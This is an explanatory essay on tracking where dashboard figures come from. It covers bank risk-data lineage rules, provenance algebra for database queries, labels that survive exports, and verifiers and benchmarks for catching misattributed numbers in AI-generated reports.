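The latest count is in the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). According to assessments that used data from June 2022, two of 31 banks that matter most to the world's financial system fully complied with all the principles. No principle had full compliance from every bank. The Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gives no new count, and *After 13 Years, Compliance with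 the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) still used the 2023 count in April.

The figure of two out of 31 banks makes lineage sound worse than the evidence shows, because the principles also cover governance, timeliness and clarity. A bank with excellent lineage could fail because its reports were late. Most banks were rated largely or fully compliant across the principles, and "largely" means only minor work remained. The Basel Committee says only that "several" banks lacked complete lineage.

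Progress has been slow, though. Kutler cites a PwC analysis in which the average rating rose by 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022. The Basel Committee points out that stricter inspections may partly explain the small increase. Its newsletter lists old systems, scattered data and the cost of keeping lineage current as continuing obstacles.

The Basel Committee also found that banks tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while running multi-year programmes to fix systemic data problems. A company that asks its own data team whether lineage is complete is likely to get a similarly generous answer. It would learn more by picking ten figures and asking someone to trace each one to its source system.

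The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects complete and up-to-date lineage for each data attribute, from capture through extraction, transformation and loading, according to its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). A diagram of which systems feed which is not enough, according to the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024), as quoted in *What is Data Lineage?*, an article by the lineage vendor Solidatus. The ECB limits this expectation to a bank's key risk indicators and the data that feed them. A retailer could similarly start with the ten or twenty figures that its board uses.

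The ECB explains that an attribute is often a column in a table. So even this demanding standard for lineage does not cover individual cells, where West's problem occurs. The guide's rules for manual work are more relevant to that problem. The ECB expects banks' data-quality policies to cover tools that staff build for themselves, which would include many spreadsheets. It also expects controls on manual workarounds, such as a second person's review and an audit trail of changes, overrides and sign-offs. A model that fills a gap is in effect overriding a missing value, so the same audit trail would suit it.

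### Why the model should not write its own label

Source labels that a language model writes for its own figures, such as "2.00m (source: ledger)", are unreliable because they come from the same process as the numbers. A language model produces likely text, and "source: ledger" is likely to appear next to a revenue figure whether or not the model received that figure from the ledger. Asking the model to write the labels would be the easiest method and would save the company a good deal of programming, but the labels would be least reliable for figures that didn't come from the ledger, which are the ones the company most needs to identify.

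The software that sends the prompt, runs the queries the model requests and passes the results back has better evidence of where a figure came from. It can log which query ran, how many rows came back and which version of the model it called. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "grounding failures" for hallucinated or unsupported output and lists provenance among the things that could help people judge AI results. For figures, that provenance has to come from the software's log.

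A failed *tool call*, meaning a request from the model for the software to do something, shows the difference. Suppose that no statistical model has filled the gap for West yet:

1. A manager asks for a paragraph on each region. The model requests West's revenue for the third quarter.
2. The software runs the query. The query is valid, but the table has no rows for West, so the database reports success and returns an empty result.
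3. The software passes the result to the model as blank text.
4. The prompt contains West's earlier quarters and asks for a revenue figure for every region. The model writes that West took 2.00m.
5. The dashboard publishes the paragraph. The log shows one query, completed without errors.

No alarm goes off, because no step technically failed. A broken connection can end the same way if the software catches the error and carries on. Replacing missing values with zero isn't safe either. The total would then be 10.00m, and the dashboard would report a 9.1% fall in revenue that may not have happened.

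If the model labels its own work, it may well label the 2.00m as a ledger figure. The software can instead treat a figure as recorded or computed only if it points to a value that a query returned. Here the query returned nothing, so the software labels the figure "stated by a language model without a source" and keeps the sentence off the page.

Giving every returned value an identifier, which the model cites and the software looks up, is a better way to apply the rule than matching digits. The number 2.00 could match an unrelated value in a large result, perhaps a count of shops, and a correct 4.20m would not match a ledger total of 4,198,734.12 until someone rounded the total.

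For figures that exist in a database, the retailer can also stop the model from typing digits at all. The model writes "West took [west_q3_revenue]", and the software replaces the placeholder with the query's result or with "not available". This prevents invented and miscopied values, but the model can still misattribute a value by putting South's placeholder in a sentence about West. This method also does not help with figures that do not come from a query, such as an amount in a scanned invoice.

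The software should also distinguish "no rows", "zero" and "connection failed" when it returns a result to the model. That makes an accurate answer more likely, but the model can still ignore the message, so the rule must also check the model's output. Programmers make mistakes in such rules, so they should test them with an empty table before the dashboard goes live.

### What a saved spreadsheet keeps

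A company usually doesn't control the software around a model that works inside a spreadsheet. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer assistants that can work on spreadsheets, and each maker decides what its assistant records. The file format also limits what any of these assistants can record.

An Excel workbook in the usual .xlsx format is a compressed folder of text files. For an ordinary cell, it stores the position, the value, the formula if there is one, and a reference to the formatting. West's cell might look like this:

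`<c r="B5"><v>2</v></c>`

The format has no standard field for who or what wrote the value. That line would be the same whether a clerk typed the 2, an import copied it from the ledger, or an assistant made it up. The saved file includes a record of the assistant's work only if that record is part of the workbook's content or the maker stores it as additional data.

| Possible record | After saving the workbook |
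|---|---|
| Formula that calls a model | Stays until someone converts it to a value |
| Formula that refers to other cells | Stays and shows the inputs, but not that a model wrote it |
| Comment on the cell | Stays until someone deletes it |
| Separate sheet that lists the changes | Stays, but may point to the wrong cells once rows move |
| Conversation in the assistant's side panel | Not part of the cell, so a colleague who opens the file may never see it |
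| Version history in a cloud service | Stays with the cloud copy and does not travel with a downloaded file |

Microsoft's discontinued =COPILOT function belonged in the first row. Version history is a weak substitute for such a formula, even in the cloud. An assistant normally works in the session of the person who opened it, so the history may well list the assistant's edits under that person's name.

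Assistants also change from month to month, and users can easily mistake a feature that lists changes in the side panel for one that stores them in the file. A company can check which one it has in ten minutes. Someone asks the assistant to fill in the figure for a missing region, saves the workbook, and sends it to a colleague who has never used the assistant. If the colleague finds only a number, the record was not saved in the file.

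Asking the assistant to add a comment to each cell it writes is worth doing, but the model writes those comments, so they have the weakness described above. A more dependable method is to save a copy of the file before the session and have a small program compare the two versions afterwards. The program lists every cell whose value or formula changed and records the time, the assistant's name and the old value on a separate sheet. If the analyst also edited the file in between, the program can't distinguish their edits from the assistant's. Those cells should be labelled "unknown" until the analyst works out who changed them, which is easiest on the same day.

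## Keeping the label through calculations, copies and exports

West's 2.00m goes into a total, the total into a growth rate, and the growth rate into a slide for the board. The label can get lost at each step unless a program or a person passes it on. For more than twenty years, database researchers have studied how to carry labels through calculations. Copies and exports need less theory, since keeping the label mostly depends on whether the new file has a place for it.

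### Where a value came from and why it appears

Suppose the retailer keeps a table of suppliers' invoices, one of which a model read from a PDF. The letters in the left-hand column identify the rows.

| Tag | Supplier | Invoice | Amount | Origin label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Alder | 118 | 30,000 | Recorded |
| r | Alder | 131 | 20,000 | Extracted from a document by a model |
| s | Birch | 64 | 40,000 | Recorded |

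*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) separates two kinds of provenance for query results. **Where-provenance** identifies the cells from which a query copied a value. If a report shows 20,000 as the amount of invoice 131, the where-provenance of that figure is the amount cell in row r, and the report can take the label "extracted" from that row.

**Why-provenance** identifies each set of rows that is enough to produce a result. If a query lists every supplier that sent an invoice, either row p or row r is enough for Alder to appear. If a query looks for possible duplicates by pairing invoices from the same supplier, Alder appears only if both rows are in the table.

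Where-provenance can't carry a label through a sum. Alder's total of 50,000 is not a copy of any cell, so it has no label to inherit. Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives two queries that always return the same travel agencies but take the agency's name from different tables. If the retailer copied labels this way, a label could change because an engineer tidied up a query. Labels need the broader relation used in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), which tracks the parts of the input that a result depends on, through copying or any other computation.

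### Calculating with labels

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses this kind of reasoning as algebra, using + where either row is enough and · where the query needs both. Alder's place in the list of suppliers becomes p + r, and the possible duplicate becomes p · r. A missing row counts as 0, so if invoice 131 turns out not to exist, r is 0. Then p + r equals p and Alder stays on the list, but p · r equals 0 and the possible duplicate disappears.

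A *semiring* is a set of values with two such operations that follow the familiar rules of arithmetic, such as a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c. It does not need subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that, for queries that filter, join and merge tables, a system can work out the expression once and substitute values from any semiring afterwards. Substituting whole numbers gives the number of copies. If someone entered invoice 131 twice, then p = 1 and r = 2, which gives 3 rows for Alder and 2 pairs.

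The values can also be labels. One semiring ranks data from public to top secret, with + taking the lower of two levels and · taking the higher. Origin labels ranked from most to least dependable would work the same way. Alder's place on the list would count as "recorded", because invoice 118 is enough to put it there. The possible duplicate would count as "extracted".

Sums need something more, as Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, showed. A total changes with every combination of rows that might drop out, so tags on rows would have to list a separate total for each combination. Three rows have seven combinations with at least one row left, and forty rows have over a trillion. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead keep the calculation inside the total. For the retailer's revenue, with one tag per region, that would be:

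N ⊗ 4.20 + S ⊗ 3.10 + E ⊗ 2.70 + W ⊗ 2.00

The symbol ⊗ attaches a tag to an amount. Setting all four tags to 1 gives a total of 12.00, and setting only W to 0 gives 10.00. A program can therefore extract West's contribution of 2.00 from the tagged total without returning to the original tables.

*ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that tracks provenance through SQL queries, including totals. Tracking is harder when a query filters on a total. If a dashboard lists only regions with revenue above 1.5m, West is on the list because of an estimate, and the comparison can't be resolved until someone decides what W is. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) presents the first complete implementation for such filters, so a company's data warehouse software probably can't handle them yet.

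### Databases that carry a mark through queries

A company can carry a simple mark through its queries without storing the full algebra. *Mimir* (Nandi, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a layer of software on top of an ordinary database. In its running example, a retail store's product table lacks some brands and categories, and a classifier fills them in. The software answers queries with its best guesses and highlights in red any cell that depends on one. It also marks rows that may not belong in the result and counts the rows it left out because of a guess.

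In one of their examples a product has a rating of 121. The analyst clicks on the number and finds that the software had matched a column with the *number* of ratings to the column for the rating itself. The 121 was real but misattributed, and the mark led straight to the cause. (A later section covers the group's study of how people use such marks.)

*Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (Feng, Huber and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler mark on each row, "certain" or "uncertain". A row marked certain is certain if the marks on the original data are right, but a row marked uncertain may be certain too. For example, a geocoder, which turns addresses into coordinates, gives two possible positions for one address. Both are in the same neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood is certain, but the row is still marked uncertain. If the database has no information about certainty, it marks every row uncertain.

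Vizier, a notebook program for data analysis, builds on that method. *Your notebook is not crumby enough, REPLace it* (Brachmann, Spoth and colleagues) calls Vizier's marks *caveats*, and each one includes a sentence explaining the doubt. Vizier passes a caveat on only if a change in the marked value could change the result. For example, if A is definitely 1, the test "A = 1 or B = 2" succeeds whatever B is, so Vizier does not pass on a caveat on B.

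For the types of query it fully supports, Vizier guarantees that an unmarked output is valid if every invalid input was marked. Companies will struggle to mark every invalid input. If an AI assistant enters 2.00 in a revenue table and nobody labels it, Vizier treats the figure as valid and adds no mark for it to the totals that include it.

The programming is fairly simple. Kennedy, in *Safe, Reusable Heuristic Data Transformation (through Caveats)*, shows how to add a hidden true-or-false column for each visible one and rewrite queries to combine them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the retailer's version could be:

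`SELECT SUM(revenue), BOOL_OR(model_generated) FROM regional_revenue`

The second expression is true if at least one of the rows in the sum is model-generated.

### Three rules for the retailer's total

The company still has to decide how to label the total. Eurostat's *A simple R package to derive flag for aggregates* calls this "not straightforward" and offers three methods. Mészáros applied them to the same six flagged values. Using a fixed ranking of flags gave "break in series", choosing the most frequent flag gave "provisional", and choosing the flag with the greatest total weight gave "unreliable".

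Choosing the most common label, or the label that covers the most revenue, would hide the fact that West's figure is an estimate. The figures for the other three regions, which make up 83% of the revenue, come from the ledger, so both methods would give the label "computed by fixed code". Only a ranking that puts "estimated" at the top would keep the warning.

Such a ranking amounts to the rule that **any model input marks the result**. It flags the 12.00m and the 9.1% growth rate. The rule is easy to program and catches every affected figure as long as the inputs have labels. However, it gives the same flag to a total that includes an estimate of only 0.01m for one small shop.

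The **model share** avoids that problem by giving the part of a total that comes from model-generated figures. Here it is 2.00/12.00, or 16.7%. Readers can see that most of the total comes from the ledger, and they may conclude that the growth rate is mostly sound too. It isn't:

| West's true revenue (millions) | True total (millions) | True growth | Model share on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
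| 2.00 | 12.00 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 1.40 | 11.40 | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | 10.80 | −1.8% | 16.7% |

The share compares West with the whole total, but growth depends on the difference between 12.00m and last year's 11.00m. West's estimate is twice that difference. If it is 10% too high, correcting it cuts the total by less than 2% but cuts growth by a fifth. Profit has the same problem, since it is also a small difference between large numbers. Positive and negative estimates can also cancel out. An estimated sale of 2.00m and an estimated refund of 2.00m would give a model share of zero, unless the company ignores the signs when adding them.

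A better rule for growth is to check **whether the conclusion survives a plausible range** for the model-generated part. Let K be the ledger revenue (10.00m), M the model-generated revenue and B last year's total (11.00m). Then:

growth = (K + M − B) / B

As before, revenue grew only if M is more than 1.00m (B − K), half of West's estimate. "Revenue grew by more than 5%" is true only if the total is above 11.55m, which would require West to have taken more than 1.55m.

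To find a plausible range, the retailer can have the model estimate each of the twelve earlier quarters, using only data from before that quarter, and compare the results with the ledger. Suppose the true figure was always between 70% and 115% of the estimate. West's range is then 1.40m to 2.30m, and growth was between 3.6% and 11.8%. The retailer can still say that revenue grew, but not that it grew by more than 5%. If the true figure had been 40% of the estimate in one of those quarters, the range would start at 0.80m and the retailer could make neither claim.

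Twelve quarters is not much evidence. Even if this quarter is like the earlier ones, there is a 2 in 13 chance (about 15%) that its error falls outside the range of the previous twelve. This quarter may also be different, because whatever broke the feed, such as a long power cut, could also have closed shops. If a language model stated a number without a source, there is no history of errors to estimate a range from, so no conclusion that depends on that number should pass.

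*Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds* (Feng, Glavic and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that automates the calculation. It stores a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound for each uncertain value, and carries all three through sums, averages and further queries. In the paper's example, Los Angeles has an infection rate of 3% to 4%, with a best guess of 3%. Other rates are uncertain too, and the average for large metropolitan areas is 6% to 12%, with a best guess of 8.5%.

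These bounds cover the worst case, so they can be wide. If the retailer estimated 100 equal shops to within 10% each, the bounds on the total would also be 10%, because the errors might all be in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the total would typically be off by about 1% or less. But one model that estimates 100 shops for the same quarter may well overestimate most of them, so the wide bounds are often safer.

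The retailer can use all three rules for different purposes. It can store the "any model input" mark for every figure and show the model share next to totals. The range check takes more work and needs a claim to test, so it suits headline figures and commentary best.

### When a model decides what to add up

All three rules can miss a model that neither produces nor changes an amount. Suppose the ledger contains 5.00m of overheads, and a model sorts the entries into marketing, repairs and travel, putting 1.20m under marketing. Every amount is a recorded figure and the addition is correct, so the model share is 0%. But if the model put 0.30m of repairs under marketing by mistake, the company spent only 0.90m on marketing. If it spent 1.00m last year, the dashboard would show a 20% rise in marketing costs when they had fallen by 10%.

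Copying labels along with amounts doesn't solve this, because the model filled in the category column and the query adds up the amount column. A total also depends on the columns that decide which rows belong in it. In Kennedy's example of average salaries by programming language, a person whose language is in doubt could belong to any group, so every group's average gets a mark. But the grand total of 5.00m needs no mark, because it includes every entry whichever category the model chose.

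A wrongly excluded row is harder to notice than a wrongly included one, because it isn't on the screen to click on. Mimir's count of omitted rows helps with this. The retailer could show a similar note under the marketing total, such as "0.40m of entries with a doubtful category left out".

The report can give a range here too. The lower bound is the sum of the entries that someone has confirmed as marketing, and the upper bound also includes every entry that might be marketing. If nobody has confirmed or ruled out any entries, the range runs from zero to 5.00m, which is useless. Rechecking a random sample of a few hundred entries, with larger amounts more likely to be selected, would give a better idea of how much money is in the wrong category.

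A model-written query can fail in the same way, since its filter determines which rows are included. The label "computed by model-written code" covers the query's result, but totals built on that result need the label too.

### When nearly every figure has a mark

Passing on every mark can lead to the opposite problem of too many marks. Suppose 1% of a company's rows are model-generated and spread at random. A total of 100 rows then has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a total of 500 rows has a chance of over 99%. Most dashboard figures combine far more rows than that, so the "any model input" rule would mark nearly everything.

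Flags do not inevitably spread to every total. In February 2019, according to Mészáros, about 5 million EU totals in Eurostat's database had a flag and about 27 million had none. The count does not show how many of the 27 million should have had one.

Grouping marks by cause makes them easier to read. Brachmann and colleagues found that even a small dataset can have thousands of potential caveats. Vizier therefore groups them by type and shows one example and a count for any group of more than three. The retailer could show "West estimated, affects 14 figures" once instead of marking each figure. Vizier's users can also acknowledge a caveat, which stops the highlighting. In a business report, acknowledging a caveat should change only the display or the verification status, not the origin label.

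The company can also store every mark but use the range check to decide which ones to display. A mark would appear only if a plausible error could change the rounded figure or a claim based on it. The check should cover all the estimates in a total together. Fifty shop estimates of 0.01m each might be too small to matter individually, but together they come to 0.50m, half of the retailer's growth.

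### Where labels get lost

A label that survives every query can still disappear when someone copies the result.

| Way of copying | What usually arrives | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paste as values | The number | The formula and any comment on the cell |
| CSV file | Text and values from one sheet | Colours, comments and other sheets |
| Screenshot | Whatever was visible | Links, pop-up notes and hidden columns |
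| Table pasted into a slide | Numbers and some formatting | The record behind each number |
| Retyping | The number, if typed correctly | Everything else |

A CSV file is a plain text table that almost any program can read, so people often use it to move data between systems. According to Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats*, saving a workbook as CSV keeps only the text and values of the active worksheet, as they appear in the cells. The file therefore loses a red background that marks estimates, or a separate sheet that lists an assistant's changes.

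Microsoft's *Apply sensitivity labels in Power BI* explains that labels such as "Confidential" stay with data exported from Power BI, its dashboard software, to Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files, but are lost on export to .csv (plain text) or .png (image) files. These labels show how confidential a whole file is, so they would not single out West. They do show that software makers can build labels that stay with data as it moves between their own products.

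For tables, the cheapest remedy is a **paired status column**, in which the label is ordinary data next to the figure:

| region | revenue | revenue_origin | revenue_status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.20 | computed by fixed code | matched to ledger |
| West | 2.00 | estimated | unchecked |

A label in its own column survives a CSV export because it is plain text. This works better than writing "2.00 est." in the revenue cell, since most programs would treat that as text and leave it out of the sum. But people can copy the revenue column without the label column, so the program that imports the file should treat missing labels as "unknown", as with uploaded spreadsheets. SDMX has a separate code for cases where an outside organisation didn't supply a status, so the company knows whom to ask.

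**Inline XBRL** attaches the information to a number on a page. XBRL is a standard for tagging financial data, and many listed companies in the US and the EU file their accounts in the inline version, which people can read like any web page. If the retailer reported in euros, West's figure might look like this in the file:

`<ix:nonFraction name="shop:Revenue" contextRef="West_2026Q3" unitRef="EUR" scale="6" decimals="-4">2.00</ix:nonFraction>`

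The reader sees only "2.00". Software can also read the concept, the unit, the scale (millions) and the precision (to the nearest 10,000) from the tag, and the entity and period from its context. This detail also makes tagged figures useful as reference answers in the checks covered in the next section. XBRL has no standard field for marking a figure as model-generated, but a company can attach a footnote to the tag or define its own element. The tag stays with the file, so it is lost when someone copies the visible "2.00" into an email.

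A **signed record** helps when several people handle a figure. The finance department digitally signs the record for West, including its value and label. If someone later changes "estimated" to "recorded", the signature no longer matches. The signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the figure is right. People can also still pass on the number without the record.

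For slides and screenshots, a link back to the figure works best. The slide shows a short record number, such as q3-west-01, with a link to the figure's current label and history. The record number is still readable in a screenshot, where the link no longer works. If the link also updates the slide automatically, 2.00m may change to 1.98m while the sentence below still refers to 9.1% growth. It is safer to keep the slide's figure fixed and show on the linked page that a newer value exists.

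### Why hidden watermarks suit large tables

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that software can detect with a secret key. It seems attractive because it would be part of the numbers, with no separate label to lose. Researchers have designed several for synthetic tables, which contain artificial rows that resemble real data. *MUSE* (2025) describes a method that adds the watermark during generation by producing several candidate rows and choosing among them. The method in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) makes small changes to a finished table so that its frequency pattern matches a secret sequence of bits.

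Detection is usually a statistical test. In a simplified version, the key assigns a random bit to each value, and a watermarked value matches its bit more often than chance. If k of n values match, the score is:

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 600 of 1,000 values match, z is 6.3, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion tables. If 6 of 10 values match, z is only 0.6, and at least 6 matches would occur by chance more than a third of the time. A single number matches half the time whether or not it has a watermark. *RaMark* (2026) tests methods in a setting with 100,000 data owners, each with a secret key. In the simplified version, one number would match about 50,000 of those keys.

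More advanced methods don't strictly need a large table. *Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* (Cui and Bi, 2026) reports reliable detection from a single observation. But an observation in a synthetic table usually has several fields, which the producer of the data is free to adjust. West's revenue is one number rounded to two decimals. Rounding hides very small changes, and the smallest visible change, to 1.99m or 2.01m, alters reported revenue by 10,000.

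A watermark would also be invisible to the manager who reads the dashboard. It is more useful when, for example, the retailer gives a software supplier 50,000 artificial customer records for testing and later needs to check whether any have ended up in its real customer database.

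## Checking a figure against its source before it is shown

A label can survive every copy and export and still read "unchecked" until someone compares the figure with its source. A program can do much of this just before the dashboard displays the figure, while the company can still hold it back. It is easy to confirm that a number appears somewhere in the source, but much harder to confirm that it is the number the sentence is about. Most of the errors that researchers have measured in recent AI systems involve a number that is in the source but is the wrong one for the sentence.

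### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a design from the World Bank for chatbots that answer questions about statistics. The model can write any number, but the *renderer*, the software that draws the page, decides which numbers get a mark. For a sentence about the retailer's northern region, it would work like this:

1. The software queries the warehouse and stores the answer as a *claim record*, with an identifier, the measure, the entity, the period, the value, the unit and details such as the dataset's version. For the North, the identifier might be `north_q3` and the value 4.198734 million.
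2. The software passes the record to the model, with an instruction to put every number from a record inside a tag. The model writes `North took <claim id="north_q3">4.20</claim> million`.
3. A *verifier*, a short program with no AI in it, looks up the record that the tag names and compares the two values under a matching policy.
4. The renderer adds a mark if the number passes, and readers can hover over the mark to see the source. A tagged number that fails gets a warning. A number without a tag appears as plain text.

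The policy sets how closely the two values must agree:

| Policy | A number passes if it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equals the stored value | Drug doses |
| Rounded | Agrees with the stored value after rounding | Growth rates |
| Alias | Equals the stored value after an approved change of scale, such as thousands | Large amounts |
| Tolerance | Is within a set margin and has a word such as "about" with it | News articles |

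In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The record contains 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The page shows a warning because the policy is "exact", which doesn't allow rounding. A dashboard with that policy would put warnings on nearly every correct figure, and people would soon ignore them.

The earlier placeholder method, in which the software fills in the digits, prevents copying errors. Tagging only detects them, but it lets the model round a number or write "about 4 million" where that reads better.

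### Testing the guarantees

Solatorio proves several properties of the design. The main one, *soundness*, is that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the policy. The proof is short because the verifier is defined to work that way. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on what counts as a match, and the design has two gaps there.

**Rounding.** The published rule rounds both numbers before comparing them:

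round(shown number) = round(stored value)

If the policy rounds both figures to whole numbers, a model's figure of 6.4% would pass against a true growth rate of 5.7%, because both become 6. At the retailer, 2.49m would pass against a ledger figure of 1.51m, and growth would appear as 13.5% when it was 4.6%. The same rule would reject 5.4% against a true 5.6%, a much smaller error.

The repair is to round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the shown number has. If the shown number has *k* decimals, it passes when:

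|shown number − stored value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵏ

A figure shown to one decimal may differ from the stored value by at most 0.05, so 6.4 fails because it differs by 0.7, while 5.7 passes. A figure shown as "6" may differ by up to 0.5, so it also passes. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-sided rule in its own checker. The policy should also set a minimum number of decimals, since "2m" would otherwise pass for both 1.51m and 2.49m.

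A figure can pass the check even when it cites the wrong record. Suppose the model writes `West took <claim id="south_q3">3.10</claim> million`. The 3.10m is the South's revenue, but the number still gets its mark because the record exists and the values agree. The verifier compares only the numbers and does not check the word "West". Solatorio concludes from the soundness proof that no fabricated value can get the mark. That is fair for values with no record behind them, but it does not cover misattributed ones.

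In a table, a program can fully check whether a figure has the right label, because the row and column show what the figure describes. For the cell in the row "West" and the column "Third-quarter revenue", the program can compare the entity, measure and period with those in the source record. In a sentence, the program first has to work out what the sentence is about. One solution is to let the software write the whole phrase ("West's third-quarter revenue was 2.00m") from the record and leave only the text around it to the model.

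Solatorio shows that a model can't obtain the verification mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the verifier ignores both. But a reader may mistake a typed tick for a real one, so the renderer should also delete lookalike symbols from the model's text.

A number without a tag never gets the mark, which is the right default, but it stays on the page, so readers have to notice that the mark is missing. A later section covers how readers respond to such marks. If the model often omits tags, many correct numbers will look doubtful. Solatorio reports that models add tags with "reasonable recall" but gives no figure.

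The design doesn't yet cover calculated figures either. A figure such as 9.1% growth isn't stored as a record, so there is nothing to check it against unless fixed code first computes it and saves the result as a record.

A match shows only that the page agrees with the record. If the gap-filling job saved its 2.00m estimate for West as a claim record, the estimate would pass the check and get the same mark as ledger revenue. The record therefore needs a field for the origin label, and the mark should read "matches estimate" or "matches ledger".

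### Why finding the number in the source proves little

Searching the warehouse for each number in the commentary, without using tags, is a simpler check but works badly. It misses even some invented numbers, because a large warehouse contains so many values that some of these numbers will match one by chance.

Suppose a figure is between 0.01m and 10.00m and has two decimals. It can then take 1,000 values. If all are equally likely and the warehouse contains *n* unrelated values in the same range, the chance that an invented figure matches at least one of them is:

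1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

| Stored values searched | Chance match, 1,000 possible values | Chance match, 100,000 possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5% |

Four regions, twelve quarters and ten measures already make 480 stored values, so it is easy to reach 500. Two extra digits make a chance match much less likely, as the last column shows, but dashboards round figures to make them readable. A search that also tries thousands, millions and percentages has several more chances to match a value by coincidence.

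Real files give results similar to the table's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of numbers from research papers written by AI agents, so that each number was wrong. They then searched the agents' own result files, and 88% of the wrong numbers still matched a value there.

Misattributed figures are worse still, because the search always finds the record they were taken from.

### NumTrace: right number, wrong account

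*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026) is the best measurement of this problem. It tested three AI agents on 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The questions covered financial statements (120), deferred executive pay (200) and investment managers' shareholdings (220). The agents searched a frozen copy of the documents, quoted the lines they needed, chose formulas and wrote a short report with citations.

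A program then scored each number separately. The *value check* tested whether the digits matched the cited source and whether any arithmetic was correct. The *binding check* tested whether the number referred to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the report gave for it.

| Agent | Passed value check | Passed binding check | Passed binding check, group holdings only |
|---|---|---|---|
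| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 43.0% |

In the group questions, the agents had to add up the shares held by a manager and its affiliates. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. The retailer would make the same mistake if it reported one shop's revenue as the whole region's.

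Other errors are closer to everyday accounting mistakes. Two agents gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million, which covers only the long-term debt due in that period. The correct total, $4,955 million, was in the same table and also included bank loans. In another filing, one of the two agents, Claude Opus 5.5, read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

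Even checking a figure against the correct answer can miss that it came from the wrong source. One agent was asked about Apple's pay rules for 2022 and took a 50% limit from the 2024 document. The figure was correct only because the limit was the same in both years, and the same method would give a wrong figure if the limit changed.

The group results come from only nine groups of managers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But agents did far better on the same form when the question was about a single manager, with 87.8 to 100% passing the binding check. This is probably because group membership depends on rules defined elsewhere, which can't be seen from the number. Company metrics often have the same problem, since nothing beside a revenue figure shows what it covers.

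Zhu and colleagues inspected 224 failures reported by the first version of the scoring program and found that 172 were the program's mistakes rather than the agent's. Fixing those mistakes raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers.

A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims scored by the final version. About 20% of the claims that had failed the binding check were correct, and about 5% of those that had passed were wrong. The analyst put the overall binding pass rate at 88.0%, compared with the scorer's 90.6%. The scorer passed too many claims about group holdings, as 11 of the 14 passed claims sampled were wrong.

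The review changed the results for copying errors most. The analyst judged 26 of 31 sampled value failures to be correct, and estimated that 99.7% of all scored numbers passed the value check. Current agents hardly ever miscopy a number in this setting. Hoang's figure of 11 to 13% for a travel agent doesn't conflict with this result, because it included other faults besides wrong numbers.

Part of the gap between the two checks comes from how Zhu and colleagues defined them. The value check ignores scale, so mistaking dollars for thousands counts as a binding error. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts as one. The agents' search was also limited. In a trial with standard queries, it found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, so some agents probably reported one firm's holding because they never saw the others.

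### What hand-labelling found in AI-written research papers

The second study asks where unsupported numbers come from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments, with all the result files still available. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong experiment, measure or run | 47 |
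| Not in the files | 6 |
| A setting or an extraction error, so not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The share is 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of three. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the only matching value was in a log file, where it was the number of seconds a step had taken.

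Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier research, and others may have been calculations that the agent never saved, so the six were not necessarily made up.

A check that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported ones. Two of the authors labelled the numbers, which is a weakness, but they labelled 48 of them separately and agreed on 45.

Before the labelling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had already built a better checker, which works without a language model:

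1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It scores each match by how many words the paper's sentence or table cell shares with the label of the stored value.
3. It repeats the search with ten wrong numbers close to the original. For 4.20 these would be 4.18, 4.22, 4.16 and so on.
4. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every wrong number.

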